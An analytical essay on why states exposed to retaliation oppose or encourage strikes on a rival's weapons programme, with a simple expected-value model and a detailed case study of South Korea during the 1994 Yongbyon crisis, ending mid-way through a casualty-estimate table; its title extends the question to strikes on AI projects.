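# Why states exposed to retaliation oppose strikes on weapons programmes, and whether the same would hold for AI

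## Why a strike can cost the neighbour more than the striker

States sometimes use or threaten force to keep a rival from acquiring a new weapon. Israel bombed a nuclear reactor in Iraq in 1981, and in 1994 the Clinton administration considered air strikes on North Korea's nuclear facilities. Most writing on such attacks concerns the attacker and the state with the programme, but a third state often has more at stake than the attacker. This state is next to the rival, depends on the attacker for its defence, and lies within range of weapons that could never reach the attacker's cities. Such neighbours sometimes object to the strike and sometimes encourage it. The same problem would arise if a government attacked a rival's artificial intelligence (AI) project for fear of the power the project might bring, since that rival would also have neighbours within easy reach.

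### The states involved

The *target* is the state whose weapons programme or AI project would be attacked. The *protector* is the stronger ally that would carry out the strike, usually the United States. *Retaliation* is the military, cyber or economic harm the target does in response. A *frontline state* is one that the target can hit back at more easily than it can hit the protector.

South Korea is the standard example. The northern neighbourhoods of Seoul, its capital, are about 30 kilometres from North Korean territory. Most of North Korea's artillery cannot fire that far, but *Lost Seoul?* (2025), a study of what a bombardment would do to the city, describes two weapons that can. The Koksan, a heavy gun, fires standard shells up to 40 kilometres and rocket-assisted shells up to 60, and a truck-mounted launcher fires rockets 40 to 60 kilometres. The study estimates far fewer deaths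 than is usual, but the shells would still land in Seoul. North Korea needs an intercontinental missile to hit an American city, and it had none in 1994. American soldiers and civilians living in South Korea would also be in danger, but the United States would suffer much less harm than South Korea.

A frontline state has a *practical veto* if it can stop a strike by objecting or withholding help, even though it has no legal right to forbid it. That help is often *access*, meaning permission to use a state's bases, ports or airspace for a military operation. A refusal matters much more when the bombers have to take off from the frontline state's runways than when they can fly from aircraft carriers or their home bases.

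### The basic calculation

A state gains from a strike if

(fall in the chance that the programme succeeds) × (its loss if the programme succeeds)

is greater than

(chance of retaliation) × (its loss from retaliation) + (other costs).

Decision analysts have built more detailed versions of this calculation. *Analysis of National Strategies to Counter a Country's Nuclear Weapons Program* presents a model that finds the strategy with the lowest combined cost of the strategy itself and its consequences, and applies it to Iran. The simpler calculation is enough to show how two allies can disagree about the same strike.

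This example uses invented units of loss. A strike would lower the programme's chance of success by 0.3, and the protector and the neighbour would each lose 100 units if the programme succeeded. The strike has a 0.5 chance of provoking retaliation, in which the protector would lose 10 units and the neighbour, which is much closer, would lose 80. There are no other losses. The protector therefore expects to gain 30 units from the strike (0.3 × 100) and lose 5 (0.5 × 10), while the neighbour expects to gain the same 30 but lose 40 (0.5 × 80).

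The two governments agree here on every fact, including how dangerous the programme is, and differ only in how much retaliation each would suffer. With the other numbers fixed, the protector favours any strike that lowers the programme's chance of success by more than 0.05, while the neighbour favours a strike only if it lowers that chance by more than 0.4, so they disagree about any strike whose effect falls between those figures.

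The protector might be able to buy the neighbour's consent, because together the two states gain 60 units and lose 45, leaving 15 to share. If shelters and missile defences cut the neighbour's loss from 80 units to below 60, it would favour the strike. Paying the neighbour afterwards would work less well, since much of the loss is in lives.

The neighbour's answer also changes with its circumstances.

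| Case (invented units) | Expected gain from the strike | Expected loss from retaliation | Gains from the strike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protector | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | Yes |
| Neighbour | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | 0.5 × 80 = 40 | No |
| Neighbour that would lose 150 if the programme succeeded | 0.3 × 150 = 45 | 0.5 × 80 = 40 | Yes |
| Neighbour that expects war anyway | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | 0.1 × 80 = 8 | Yes |
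| Protector, strike that only delays | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | Yes |
| Neighbour, strike that only delays | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 0.5 × 80 = 40 | No |

The neighbour with 150 units at stake is a state that believes the weapon is meant for it. Its government may think the country would not survive if the programme succeeded, whereas the protector would only face a more difficult world. The size of this loss in any real case is debatable, and scholars disagree about whether the spread of nuclear weapons makes war more likely. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, notes that some expect more nuclear wars and more chances for terrorists to get a bomb, while others think the weapons keep the peace by making war too destructive.

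A strike may add less danger for a neighbour that expects war anyway. Suppose the neighbour puts the chance that the target will attack it at 0.4 if nobody strikes the programme, and at 0.5 if a strike goes ahead with its support. Only the extra 0.1 counts against the strike, because the neighbour faces the other 0.4 either way.

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps examined the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that the prospect of retaliation did not deter the attackers. Attacks were more likely when a state believed that the country with the programme might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. That fits a protector with 100 units at stake and 10 to lose. It is weaker evidence about neighbours, since the data cover what potential strikers did and not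 what their exposed allies wanted. Still, it is a reason not to assume that fear of retaliation always prevents a strike, and some strikers in such cases are themselves within easy reach of the target.

### Strikes that only delay

Bombs destroy buildings and machines more easily than they destroy knowledge or the wish for a weapon. If the target can rebuild, the strike delays the programme and may reduce its chance of eventual success by 0.1 instead of 0.3. The protector still gains a little, but the neighbour now faces an expected loss of 40 units for a gain of 10. Even the neighbour with 150 units at stake now opposes the strike, because its gain falls to 15.

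A protector might propose to strike again whenever the target rebuilds, but each strike brings its own chance of retaliation. Three strikes that each take 0.1 off the programme's chances would add up to the full reduction of 0.3. If nothing else changes between rounds, each country gains 30 units over the three strikes, but the protector loses 15 and the neighbour loses 120. Repeated bombing is therefore much easier for a distant protector to accept than for the neighbour.

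Formal work on preventive war supports the same conclusion about durability. Bas and Coe (2011) modelled the spread of new military technologies and found that, when one side already has the technology, war to keep the other from getting it is more likely if the expected shift in power is large, probable and durable. A later model, *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), deals with timing. One state works on a weapon while the other watches with imperfect information, and if they reach no deal, the watching state delays its attack until the weapon seems imminent. The model includes only these two states. For a frontline state, a strike at the last moment is harder to call unnecessary, but the delay also gives the target more time to prepare its retaliation.

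Operation Opera, the Israeli attack of 1981, is the usual example of a strike whose success may not have lasted. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* argues that Iraq's later programme might well have produced a bomb if the war of 1991 had not brought a further attack on the same site. The political scientist Scott Silverstone uses the case to illustrate what he calls the preventive war paradox, in which a military action achieves its immediate aim but leaves the attacker less secure in the long run. In terms of the calculation, a strike can leave the programme's chances unchanged or even raise them, and then not even the protector gains. The history can also be read more favourably, since a strike that only held Iraq back until the war of 1991 would still have been useful. Delay has value when there is reason to expect that something else will intervene in the meantime.

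### The neighbour as hostage

In practice, the target chooses whether to retaliate and against whom, so the chance of retaliation is not the fixed number assumed so far. The target also has good reasons to tell the neighbour its plans in advance.

Thomas Schelling's "The Diplomacy of Violence", the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), distinguishes brute force from coercion. Brute force takes or destroys something without anybody's cooperation. Coercion uses the power to hurt, threatening pain so that the other side will choose to act differently. A strike on a weapons plant is mostly brute force, because bombs can destroy the plant whether or not the target cooperates. The threat to retaliate is coercion. A target too weak to stop the bombers may still be able to hurt somebody in response.

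According to Schelling, a coercive threat works only if whoever makes it knows what the adversary treasures. The adversary must also understand which behaviour will bring the pain and believe it can avoid the pain by behaving otherwise. The threat is most effective while held in reserve. Schelling describes hostages as the power to hurt "in its purest form". His examples include Genghis Khan, who made captives march in front of his army as the first victims of any resistance, and reports from the Korean War that North Korean and Chinese forces housed prisoners near strategic targets to discourage bombing.

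The same reasoning applies to an opponent's ally. Schelling came close to this point when he doubted whether the United States could destroy Russia without Western Europe being devastated in the process. A target that cannot reach the protector's cities can threaten the neighbour's instead. The protector's superior strength helps only to the extent that it can destroy the target's weapons before they do damage.

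This deters the protector only if it cares what happens to the neighbour. Suppose it counts the neighbour's gains and losses as its own. With the original numbers, it would compare a joint gain of 60 with a joint loss of 45, and would still strike. If the neighbour lost 120 units to retaliation instead of 80, the joint loss would be 65 and the protector would hold back, even though its own losses had not changed. A protector that cared less would be stopped only by a worse threat. Steve Bannon, President Trump's chief strategist during the 2017 crisis with North Korea, appeared to reason in this way. *Lost Seoul?* quotes him ruling out a military solution until someone could show how to avoid mass deaths in Seoul from conventional weapons, and concluding, "they got us." His remark does not settle what the president would have done, but it shows that a senior official of the protector treated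 the ally's exposure as a reason for restraint before the ally had exercised any veto.

### Entrapment and abandonment

The neighbour also worries about what its objection will do to the alliance. *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (Snyder, 1984) gives the standard account of this problem. When states decide how firmly to support an ally, they weigh the fear that the ally will draw them into a war they did not choose (*entrapment*) against the fear that it will leave them without protection or out of a deal (*abandonment*). Snyder credited both ideas to Michael Mandelbaum.

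Easing one fear makes the other worse. *High, Dry and Allied* (Rubin, 2026) explains that if a state keeps its distance from an ally's military plans, the ally has reason to doubt it and may look for a better partner. If the state instead supports the ally unconditionally, it encourages the ally to take risks at the state's expense.

Most research on entrapment looks at a strong state's fear of being drawn into war by a weaker ally. RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* considers whether American commitments embolden smaller allies to start trouble, and reports that scholars have found no case in which the United States went to war for that reason. A frontline state fears instead that its protector will start a war and that the target will fight much of it on the frontline state's soil.

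*Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma* (Peh, Park and Paik, 2026) explains why a weaker ally can feel both fears sharply at the same time. Such an ally has little control over its protector, lives with the consequences of what the protector does, and has nowhere else to go for protection. Japan was in this position in the late 1950s. It hosted American bases, so it feared being drawn into a conflict between the United States and the Soviet Union or China, but its security treaty gave it no good way to influence American conduct. A state this dependent can hardly threaten to leave the alliance, so Peh and colleagues expect it to argue its case in private consultations, seek support from other countries, and offer the adversary inducements to negotiate.

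This dependence can change a government's answer. Suppose, adding to the invented numbers, that opposing the strike carries a 0.1 chance of losing the protector, and that this would be a loss of 150 units. The expected loss from opposing the strike is then 15, while the strike itself would bring the neighbour a net loss of 10 (40 against 30). The neighbour does better to support a strike that harms it than to risk the alliance by blocking it.

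The protector also has something to lose. Snyder distinguished direct dependence, the need for an ally's help in one's own defence, from indirect dependence, the strategic interest in keeping an ally from falling under an enemy's control. The United States did not need Western European armies to defend its own territory, but it had a strong interest in containing Soviet power in Western Europe. A protector that has such an interest, or needs the neighbour's airfields, cannot easily punish the neighbour for objecting to a strike, so the neighbour can object more strongly.

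### Why public and private positions can differ

The neighbour speaks to the protector and the target at the same time, and wants different things from them. According to Snyder, a state in this position tries to restrain its ally without alienating it, and to deter its opponent without provoking it. No single message serves all four aims, so a government may tell its protector one thing in private and say another in public, though leaks limit how much the two can differ.

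Schelling's point about assurance explains why the public message matters. A target that wants neighbours to stay out of a war has to offer them some prospect of safety if they do, so a state that looks neutral may suffer less retaliation than one that has publicly endorsed the strike. Seoul acted on a similar worry in January 1994, when discussions about deploying American Patriot missiles leaked. Peh and colleagues recount that it publicly denied that any decision had been made and postponed further talks for fear of provoking Pyongyang. The Patriot is a defensive weapon, so the episode shows that a frontline government can be cautious even about protecting itself.

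The neighbour with 150 units at stake gains 45 from the strike and expects to lose 40, so its net gain from open support is 5. If a public objection lowers the chance of retaliation against it from 0.5 to 0.3, its expected loss falls to 24 and its net gain rises to 21. The protector might take the objection seriously and call off the strike, but objecting is still better for the neighbour than open support as long as the chance that the strike goes ahead stays above about one in four. If the neighbour privately encourages the protector first, there is little risk that the objection will stop the strike.

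Appearing neutral can also lead a state to favour a strike it would otherwise oppose. The original neighbour, with 100 units at stake, opposed the strike because its expected loss of 40 exceeded its expected gain of 30. If it can convincingly stand aside, so that its chance of suffering retaliation is again 0.3, its expected loss falls to 24 and it benefits overall. Such a government might object in public and refuse to take part, but privately welcome the strike.

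This makes public statements poor evidence of what a government wants. A government that dreads the strike and one that hopes for it may issue the same statement, which is why Saudi Arabia's private position before the 2026 war with Iran matters so much to the argument. Refusing access is more informative because it can stop an operation. But it is also ambiguous when the protector has other bases to fly from, since the refusal then barely hinders the strike and may still make the neighbour safer. Appearing to oppose the strike protects a neighbour only if the target believes it. A target that regards every host of American forces as a participant will see no reason to spare one that objected.

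### Three views of what frontline states do

One view is that frontline states oppose strikes because they would bear the retaliation, and can stop a strike because the protector will not or cannot act without them. A second view is that they object but the protector decides, acting on its own interests and from its own bases, and accepting some damage to the alliance. A third is that the most threatened states push for the strike because they would lose the most if the programme succeeded.

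The first and third views differ on whether the neighbour fears the programme more than the war, and on whether it thinks that war is coming anyway. The first and second agree that the neighbour objects, but differ on whether the protector needs its territory and how heavily the protector weighs harm to an ally against danger to itself. For all three views, it is hard to find out what a government wanted when it had good reason to hide it. It is also unclear whether a neighbour's position changes once the first missiles have landed and staying out no longer keeps it safe.

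## The view that frontline states oppose strikes and can stop them: Seoul in 1994

The best evidence that a frontline state will oppose a strike and can prevent it comes from South Korea in 1994. The United States prepared to bomb Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear complex, but did not. Kim Young-sam, South Korea's president at the time, later said he had persuaded President Clinton not to attack.

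South Korean leaders had good reason to object to a strike, because no likely gain from destroying a reactor could make up for the losses they expected in a war. In April 1994 the defence minister, Rhee Byong Tae, met his American counterpart, William Perry, in Seoul and told him that in another war "the country will be totally wiped out". According to a cable that the National Security Archive (2014) published, Rhee recalled that the Korean War had caused two million casualties and separated ten million people from their families. He said a new war would be 100 times worse and would turn everything South Korea had built since then to ashes. Taken literally, that would mean more casualties than the two Koreas had people, but it conveys how his government thought about another war.

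Kim's own account goes much further. At a 2003 news conference covered by Fox News, he said Clinton had told him by telephone that the United States was about to bomb Yongbyon. Kim argued that such an attack must never take place because it would start an all-out war and North Korean artillery would hit Seoul. He said he also told Clinton that he could not send a single one of South Korea's 650,000 troops into battle. In a 2009 radio interview, reported in Na's *US Planned Attack on Yongbyon in 1994*, he said the United States would have gone ahead if he had not objected.

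Closing South Korea's airfields might not have been enough to stop the bombing. The Washington Examiner's *History lesson* (2025), whose author covered the Pentagon for CNN in 1994, describes a plan that combined F-117 stealth aircraft with cruise missiles launched from ships. But in a 2002 *Washington Post* article, which Dawn's *Clinton almost attacked N.Korea* (2002) summarises, Perry and his assistant secretary, Ashton Carter, recalled that they had also prepared to mobilise hundreds of thousands of American troops for the war that would probably follow. The United States probably could not have fought that war without South Korea's ports, roads and army. An ally can therefore have a practical veto over a strike if its protector would need its help afterwards, even if the protector needs little help with the strike itself.

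There is also evidence that these officials took allied consent seriously. In the late 1990s Perry and Ashton Carter reviewed American policy towards North Korea and considered trying to bring down its government. In his Senate testimony, *Three Crises with North Korea* (2003), Carter says one reason for rejecting the idea was that the allies would not have supported it.

### From the fuel rods to the Agreed Framework

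*Going Critical*, a history of the crisis by the American negotiators Wit, Poneman and Gallucci, begins in 1980, when an American spy satellite photographed the foundations of a five-megawatt reactor at Yongbyon, about 100 kilometres north of Pyongyang (chapter online at Brookings, 2016). The reactor was dangerous because its used fuel would contain plutonium. A chemical process called reprocessing can extract that plutonium for use in a bomb.

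At first the allies avoided even discussing force. Wampler (2019), in *The United States and the North Korea Nuclear Threat*, describes papers from late 1991 in which Dick Cheney, then the American defence secretary, told South Korean and Japanese leaders that the United States should not consider "military measures", because discussing them could damage the diplomacy. Avoiding the subject became harder in March 1993, when North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. American officials spent the following weeks debating whether to go to war or negotiate. *VOA Note #7* (2008), an account of those weeks, reports that Seoul firmly opposed both.

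The South Korean government was new to the problem. Kil (1994), in *South Korea's Policy Making Process on North Korea's Nuclear Issue*, explains that former professors held the four main posts and that the country had left nuclear questions to the United States for decades. Two of the four wanted a conciliatory policy and two were more suspicious of the North. The balance shifted in December 1993, when a conservative replaced the unification minister, the most conciliatory of the four.

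On 19 March 1994 a North Korean negotiator threatened to turn Seoul into a "sea of fire". The immediate effect, Kil writes, was that hardliners gained support in South Korean politics and the press, and the president's staff began seeking international backing for sanctions. From Schelling's account of hostages, one would have expected South Korea to plead for restraint instead. A threat of this kind may frighten a government and also make it politically damaging to show fear.

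The crisis became acute in May. On the 13th North Korea announced that it was replacing the reactor's fuel, although the United States had warned it not to unload the rods without inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) present. North Korea moved the rods to a storage pond in a way that made it hard to work out how the reactor had operated, and therefore how much plutonium the country might already have. American intelligence suspected that it had enough for one or two bombs. According to the Washington Examiner, the unloaded fuel could provide enough for five or six more. The United States broke off negotiations.

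Washington then turned to sanctions, with Seoul's agreement. On 3 June Clinton spoke to Kim, who was in Moscow. According to the *Statement by the Press Secretary on the President's Telephone Conversations* (1994), in the Public Papers of the Presidents, they agreed to pursue sanctions in the United Nations Security Council next. Clinton also repeated that he wanted a diplomatic solution. North Korea had declared that it would regard sanctions as an act of war. Kim was therefore willing to run some risk of war to put pressure on the North, even if he would not accept an air strike.

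Meanwhile, Perry had ordered the Pentagon to plan a strike on Yongbyon with conventional precision weapons. Ashton Carter testified that the planners were very confident it would work. They expected to wreck the reactor, bury the plutonium and set North Korea's nuclear ambitions back by many years, without spreading radioactive material downwind. They also thought that North Korea might well respond by sending its army across the border and bombarding Seoul with artillery and missiles. The United States and its allies would win, but they would have to fight in Seoul's crowded suburbs.

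Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, expected less from the bombing. In an interview that the Washington Examiner quotes, he said that nobody thought a strike would stop the weapons programme, and that its purpose would be to hurt North Korea enough to make it negotiate. His view makes the strike look much worse for Seoul, which would have risked war for a delay and a better chance of talks.

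By mid-June the United States was also preparing to send more troops. At a 1999 briefing (Nautilus Institute, *Perry Albright Press Briefing*, 2015), Perry said that Washington had been within a day of imposing severe sanctions and close to a military conflict. Don Oberdorfer's *The Two Koreas* describes several options for reinforcement, from about 2,000 support troops to tens of thousands of soldiers. The middle option would have added about 10,000, and *North Korea's Nuclear Program Summoned by the Iran War* (Lee, 2026) gives the same number. Reinforcements would protect South Korea if sanctions led to war, but North Korea might take their arrival as a sign that an attack was coming and act first.

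Evacuating civilians carried the same danger. Plans to send home embassy staff and military families were moving ahead, and Lee writes that the American ambassador, James Laney, hurriedly sent his grandchildren back to the United States. Kim later said he had learned that Laney was about to announce the departure of embassy families, which Kim saw as a step the United States usually takes on the eve of a war.

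On 16 June Perry and the military chiefs met Clinton in the White House to go through the options. Perry wrote later that they were about to offer the president a choice between letting North Korea build a nuclear arsenal and blocking it at the risk of a destructive war. During the meeting former president Jimmy Carter, who was in Pyongyang on an unofficial visit, telephoned to tell Gallucci that a deal was possible and that he was about to describe it on CNN. The Washington Examiner recounts that officials gathered around televisions, furious at Carter for upstaging them. After that, Clinton would have found it very hard to order an attack.

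North Korea agreed to freeze the main parts of its programme during the talks. It promised not to refuel the reactor or reprocess the used fuel, and to let inspectors stay. Its leader, Kim Il Sung, died on 8 July, which interrupted the talks. On 21 October the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. Under it, North Korea was to freeze and eventually dismantle its facilities in return for fuel oil and two light-water reactors, which are less suited to making plutonium for weapons.

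The freeze at Yongbyon lasted eight years. Ashton Carter estimated that without it North Korea could have had about fifty bombs' worth of plutonium by 2003. The agreement did not end weapons work elsewhere, and North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2006. Some South Koreans have since concluded that the strike should have gone ahead. Hankyoreh's *S. Korean presidential contender claims N. Korea wouldn't have nukes* (2021) covers a primary debate in which the decision not to strike was still an issue. If Kim did stop the bombing, he may deserve blame as well as credit, depending on how one weighs a war in 1994 against a nuclear-armed North Korea now.

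### Kim's claim to have stopped the strike

Kim told the story several times, and the details changed. The Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 24 May, 2000* (2000) summarises the earliest of three versions, which he gave in a 2000 interview with a Korean newspaper.

| | 2000 | 2003 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the argument | June 1994, about three days before Jimmy Carter reached Seoul | None given | 1994 |
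| Length | 32 minutes | Several calls, some over 40 minutes | Calls at all hours |
| American fleet | One carrier and other warships | One carrier and seven cruisers and destroyers | Two carriers and 33 destroyers |
| Who heard the refusal to commit troops | Ambassador Laney | Clinton | Not mentioned |

The larger fleet in Kim's later account does not prove that he invented the argument, since he was describing events up to 15 years old and people often misremember numbers. Still, 33 destroyers would have been a large part of the American navy's total, so the 2009 version is hard to accept as it stands. The change in who heard his refusal is a more serious problem. Telling an ambassador that the South Korean army will not move sends a strong message, but it is different from telling the American president directly that the United States would have to fight alone.

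The Japan Times, in a short article published after Kim's funeral, quotes another version from his memoir, in which Clinton telephones at dawn and Kim warns him that air strikes would immediately lead North Korea to open fire on South Korean cities from the border. The article credits Kim with possibly preventing a second Korean war. It also states that Clinton, Perry and Ashton Carter had decided to strike, but Perry and Carter wrote only that they had prepared a plan and were ready to use it. Clinton had not ordered a strike, so even if the quarrel took place, Kim may have been arguing against something that was still only an option.

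American records neither confirm nor rule out his story. The Clinton Library's *Memcon w/ Pres Kim of South Korea 14 Jul* (1994) belongs to a declassified file of seven conversations the two presidents held from December 1993 to December 1994. None includes an argument about bombing. In the call closest to the crisis, on 22 June, Clinton and Kim spent 15 friendly minutes welcoming North Korea's offer of a freeze and the prospect of a summit between the two Koreas. Clinton told Kim to call him at any time, day or night.

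However, that file is incomplete. It has no record of the 3 June conversation that the White House announced publicly, so it may lack others. Kim's version from 2000 would place the quarrel in the following ten days or so, for which the file contains nothing. The missing record therefore does not show that there was no call. The friendly tone on 22 June is only weak evidence against his account, since two presidents who had quarrelled about a strike might well be polite once the danger had passed.

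The timing is a bigger problem for Kim's story. He said that Clinton gave way and proposed a secret telephone line between their offices, and that a White House team arrived three days later, at about the same time as Jimmy Carter. If so, Clinton had backed down several days before 16 June, when Perry was still briefing him on military options and the plan for defending South Korea. Both accounts can be true only if Clinton had already dropped the air strike and was now considering reinforcements and sanctions, which could also have led to war. That is possible, but Kim would then have stopped only one of the measures that risked war, and he supported another, the sanctions.

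American participants give Jimmy Carter's visit and the negotiations most of the credit. Perry told Frontline's *Kim's Nuclear Gamble* that the United States had been willing to risk war and had seriously considered striking the reactor. The programme credits Carter's intervention with the return to negotiations. Gallucci's account centres on the telephone call from Pyongyang. Ashton Carter told the Senate that the Agreed Framework had averted the war, without mentioning any objection from Kim Young-sam.

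These witnesses are not neutral either. Gallucci negotiated the Agreed Framework, and Perry supported it. Officials who had been ready to attack may also prefer to remember a diplomatic opening rather than an ally's refusal. Kil, who wrote in 1994 and had no part in the American decisions, explains Clinton's change of course less flatteringly. A sanctions resolution seemed unlikely to pass because China was reluctant and Russia ambivalent. Experts also doubted that sanctions would work or that anybody could predict North Korea's military response. Kil believes Clinton needed a way out and deliberately exaggerated what Carter had achieved. Kil also gives Kim no role in preventing an attack, though a researcher outside government might not have known about a secret call.

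American officials could reasonably doubt Kim's threat to keep South Korea's 650,000 troops out of a war. The United States would need them only if North Korea retaliated, and if it bombarded Seoul and sent its army south, they would have to fight whatever Kim had promised. He could more plausibly have refused to help beforehand, by not mobilising his forces or not receiving American reinforcements. That would have made the opening days of a war more dangerous for both allies, and Washington would have had to take it seriously.

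Perry told Rhee in April that "We will not initiate war" while arguing for a stronger defence and, if necessary, sanctions. Rhee agreed. The cable is heavily redacted, but the published parts do not show Rhee objecting to a strike plan. Rhee's warning is evidence that South Korea dreaded war, but weaker evidence that its government knew about the bombing plan at that stage and tried to block it.

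Park Yong-soo, in *김영삼정부 북핵위기 대응의 한계에 대한 재평가* (a reassessment of the Kim government's response to the crisis), describes a prevailing opinion among South Korean scholars that Kim's government did not help to avert the danger and wasted the opportunities that followed. Park disagrees in part. He argues that Kim had considerable influence on Washington through regular coordination, but blames the government's failures on Kim's rigidity.

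The evidence for Kim's veto is therefore thin. South Korea's vulnerability probably did more to restrain Washington than anything Kim said. A former American official told PBS that everyone understood how much damage North Korea could do to the South in response to a strike on Yongbyon. Tens of thousands of American soldiers were also stationed in the South, so the United States had its own losses to consider as well as South Korea's. American officials could weigh these risks without a call from Seoul, and if the risks were why they held back, Kim did not veto the strike.

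### Seoul's fear of a soft deal

Kim's government distrusted the American negotiations with North Korea almost from the start, which suggests that avoiding war was not his only aim. Kil reports that South Korean officials worried that Jimmy Carter's trip to Pyongyang might look like appeasement on the eve of sanctions, though most American participants credit the trip with ending the crisis. Kim recalled in 2000 that he had asked Carter to tell Kim Il Sung how serious the situation was and that he wished to avoid war. He may have wanted Carter to deliver the message but not to negotiate.

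When North Korea offered a summit between the two Koreas, Kim Young-sam accepted so quickly that he surprised his own staff. Kil attributes this to his fear that Washington and Pyongyang would settle the matter without him. Kim Il Sung's death then ended hopes of an early summit, while the American talks with North Korea in Geneva continued.

Kim began to complain in August. In a call on the 16th, recorded in the Clinton Library file, he told Clinton that the latest statement from Geneva contained nothing about dialogue between the Koreas. He said many South Koreans felt excluded from talks about their own peninsula. He wanted inspections of the suspect sites at Yongbyon before North Korea received a new reactor, and the reactor to be a South Korean model. He also thought it unwise to rush into a settlement with a government whose new leader had not appeared in public for a month. Clinton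 replied that North Korea would have to accept the inspections before it got the reactor.

In a summary dated 18 August and headed "Anxiety Attack", which the National Security Archive released, American intelligence analysts described Kim as trying to slow the improvement in relations between Washington and Pyongyang and to tie the reactors to talks between the Koreas. They thought either step could hinder the negotiations. Seoul, which a few months earlier had feared that American pressure would start a war, now wanted more pressure than the Americans thought the talks could withstand.

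The disagreement was sharpest on 14 October, a week before the signing. The two presidents talked for 48 minutes, the longest call in the file. Clinton first raised the trouble a recent *New York Times* article had caused and said the allies should settle their differences in private. He then listed what North Korea was expected to accept, including inspections and South Korean-type reactors.

Kim answered that this was the most important crisis of his presidency. He said that conservatives, the middle class and people friendly to the United States had supported him but had now turned against both him and the Americans. He assured Clinton that he did not suspect a secret deal, but warned that South Koreans would find it hard to accept an agreement that did not require North Korea to talk to the South. He said that he would not trust North Korea even if it signed, and that the United States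 seemed to be in a hurry. He also agreed that there was "no question" the allies should prevent war.

Kim could have confused this call with the one he described in 2003. Both were long and tense, and he was recalling several difficult conversations years later, but nothing in the file proves that he did. The October record shows that he could argue frankly with Clinton, which makes an earlier quarrel more believable. But in the argument we can read, he is resisting a compromise, not an attack.

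Seoul feared both being drawn into a war and being abandoned in a deal, which helps explain its position. Kim wanted the United States to be firm enough to win real concessions but cautious enough to avoid a war, and to settle nothing without him. These aims conflicted, because demanding more in Geneva would make the talks more likely to fail, and failure would bring back the military options. Officials in Washington could reasonably find this frustrating, but the position was not irrational for a government that would suffer most from a war and would have to live beside whatever a bad agreement left in place.

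South Korea did get some of what it wanted. North Korea accepted the South Korean reactor design in principle, and the final text committed it to dialogue with the South. Seoul also had to pay for much of the agreement. Winston Lord, a senior State Department official, put its contribution at about $3 billion in a November 1994 memorandum held in the National Security Archive collection. Lord advised the secretary of state not to praise Seoul for paying the "lion's share", since such praise could make South Koreans see the agreement as an American gain at their expense. Seoul's influence on the terms of the deal is much better documented than its influence on the decision not to bomb, and may be what Park has in mind.

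### Japan's hesitation

Japan had less to fear from artillery, but it hosted American forces and lay within range of North Korea's Nodong, a medium-range missile. The Clinton administration wanted Japan's help in case the crisis led to a blockade or the limited use of force. Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough U.S. Demand for Support* (2025), based on newly released Japanese records, reports that Washington asked Japan to let American forces use its civilian airports and ports and to have Japanese forces help clear mines.

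Japan's prime minister, Morihiro Hosokawa, met Clinton in Washington on 11 February 1994. When Secretary of State Warren Christopher asked for support, Hosokawa could only promise to respond "within the law". His government believed it could not legally use force to defend an ally, which made it difficult for Japan to take part directly in a blockade.

Members of Congress were not impressed. George Mitchell, the Senate majority leader, asked Hosokawa to specify what Japan was unable to do, and said he did not understand why the United States should worry about North Korea if a neighbouring country was not deeply concerned. Hosokawa replied that Japan was very concerned, citing the Nodong, and would certainly help.

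Mitchell was puzzled because he thought Japan's closeness to the threat should make it more willing to act, but that closeness also exposed Japan to retaliation. The next month, in Beijing, the Chinese premier, Li Peng, urged patience and told Hosokawa that the United States was too far away to have fundamental interests in the region. Li thought this distance made the United States less entitled to act.

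Hosokawa's legal difficulty may have been entirely sincere, but it left the Americans unsure which ports and airfields they could count on in a war. A government in that position can make an operation harder without saying that it opposes it. Hosokawa did not tell Clinton to call off an operation, so Japan's behaviour does not amount to a veto.

### How much damage Seoul would have suffered

Kim and Rhee spoke as if a war would destroy their country. In 2003 Kim said it would have killed or injured tens of millions of South Koreans, out of a population of about 45 million. Military officers and researchers have given much lower estimates, which range from a few thousand casualties to a million deaths, largely because they describe different events.

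The casualty estimates that American officials made in 1994 are for a full-scale war. Oberdorfer reports that Perry and the military chiefs told Clinton in May to expect 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in the first 90 days, along with a great many North Korean and civilian casualties. General Gary Luck, who commanded the allied forces in South Korea, thought a full-scale war could kill as many as a million people, including 80,000 to 100,000 Americans.

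Later accounts often blur what these numbers mean. The Washington Examiner gives the Pentagon's estimate as up to a million military and civilian *casualties* on both sides, which normally includes the wounded as well as the dead. Lee writes that the Clinton administration expected at least 500,000 *deaths* if North Korea struck Seoul and other cities. He gives no source, but the number is close to the 490,000 South Korean military casualties in Oberdorfer and may come from there. If so, a forecast of soldiers killed and wounded over three months has become a forecast of people killed by a bombardment.

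In a 2012 study for the Nautilus Institute, Roger Cavazos estimated the casualties from North Korean artillery alone. He expected about 3,000 in the first few minutes if North Korea aimed mainly at military targets, and about 30,000 in a short time if it fired into Seoul. In a longer bombardment, he estimated that around 64,000 people would die on the first day, most of them in the first three hours. The rate would then fall as people reached shelters and the allies started destroying the guns. Cavazos also allowed for shells that fail to explode and guns that cannot reach the city.

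In a 2017 report on military options, the US Congressional Research Service estimated that 30,000 to 300,000 people would die in the first days of fighting, assuming North Korea used only conventional weapons. The report drew on a belief that North Korean artillery could fire 10,000 rounds a minute at Seoul. Even if the artillery reached that rate at the start, it could not sustain it for long, because rocket launchers must reload once their tubes are empty. The upper end of the range therefore depends heavily on how long the guns survive and how quickly people take cover.

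In 2020, RAND modelled five artillery attacks, the longest lasting an hour. Its estimates ran from about 4,500 casualties, for a short barrage against an industrial site, to more than 200,000, for an hour of fire at populated areas along the border. The largest estimate covers Seoul and also towns within range of thousands of guns that cannot hit the capital. An hour of fire at central Seoul would cause about 130,000 casualties in RAND's model.

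| Estimate | Event | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| US military chiefs, 1994 | First 90 days of a war | American and South Korean soldiers killed or wounded | 542,000 |
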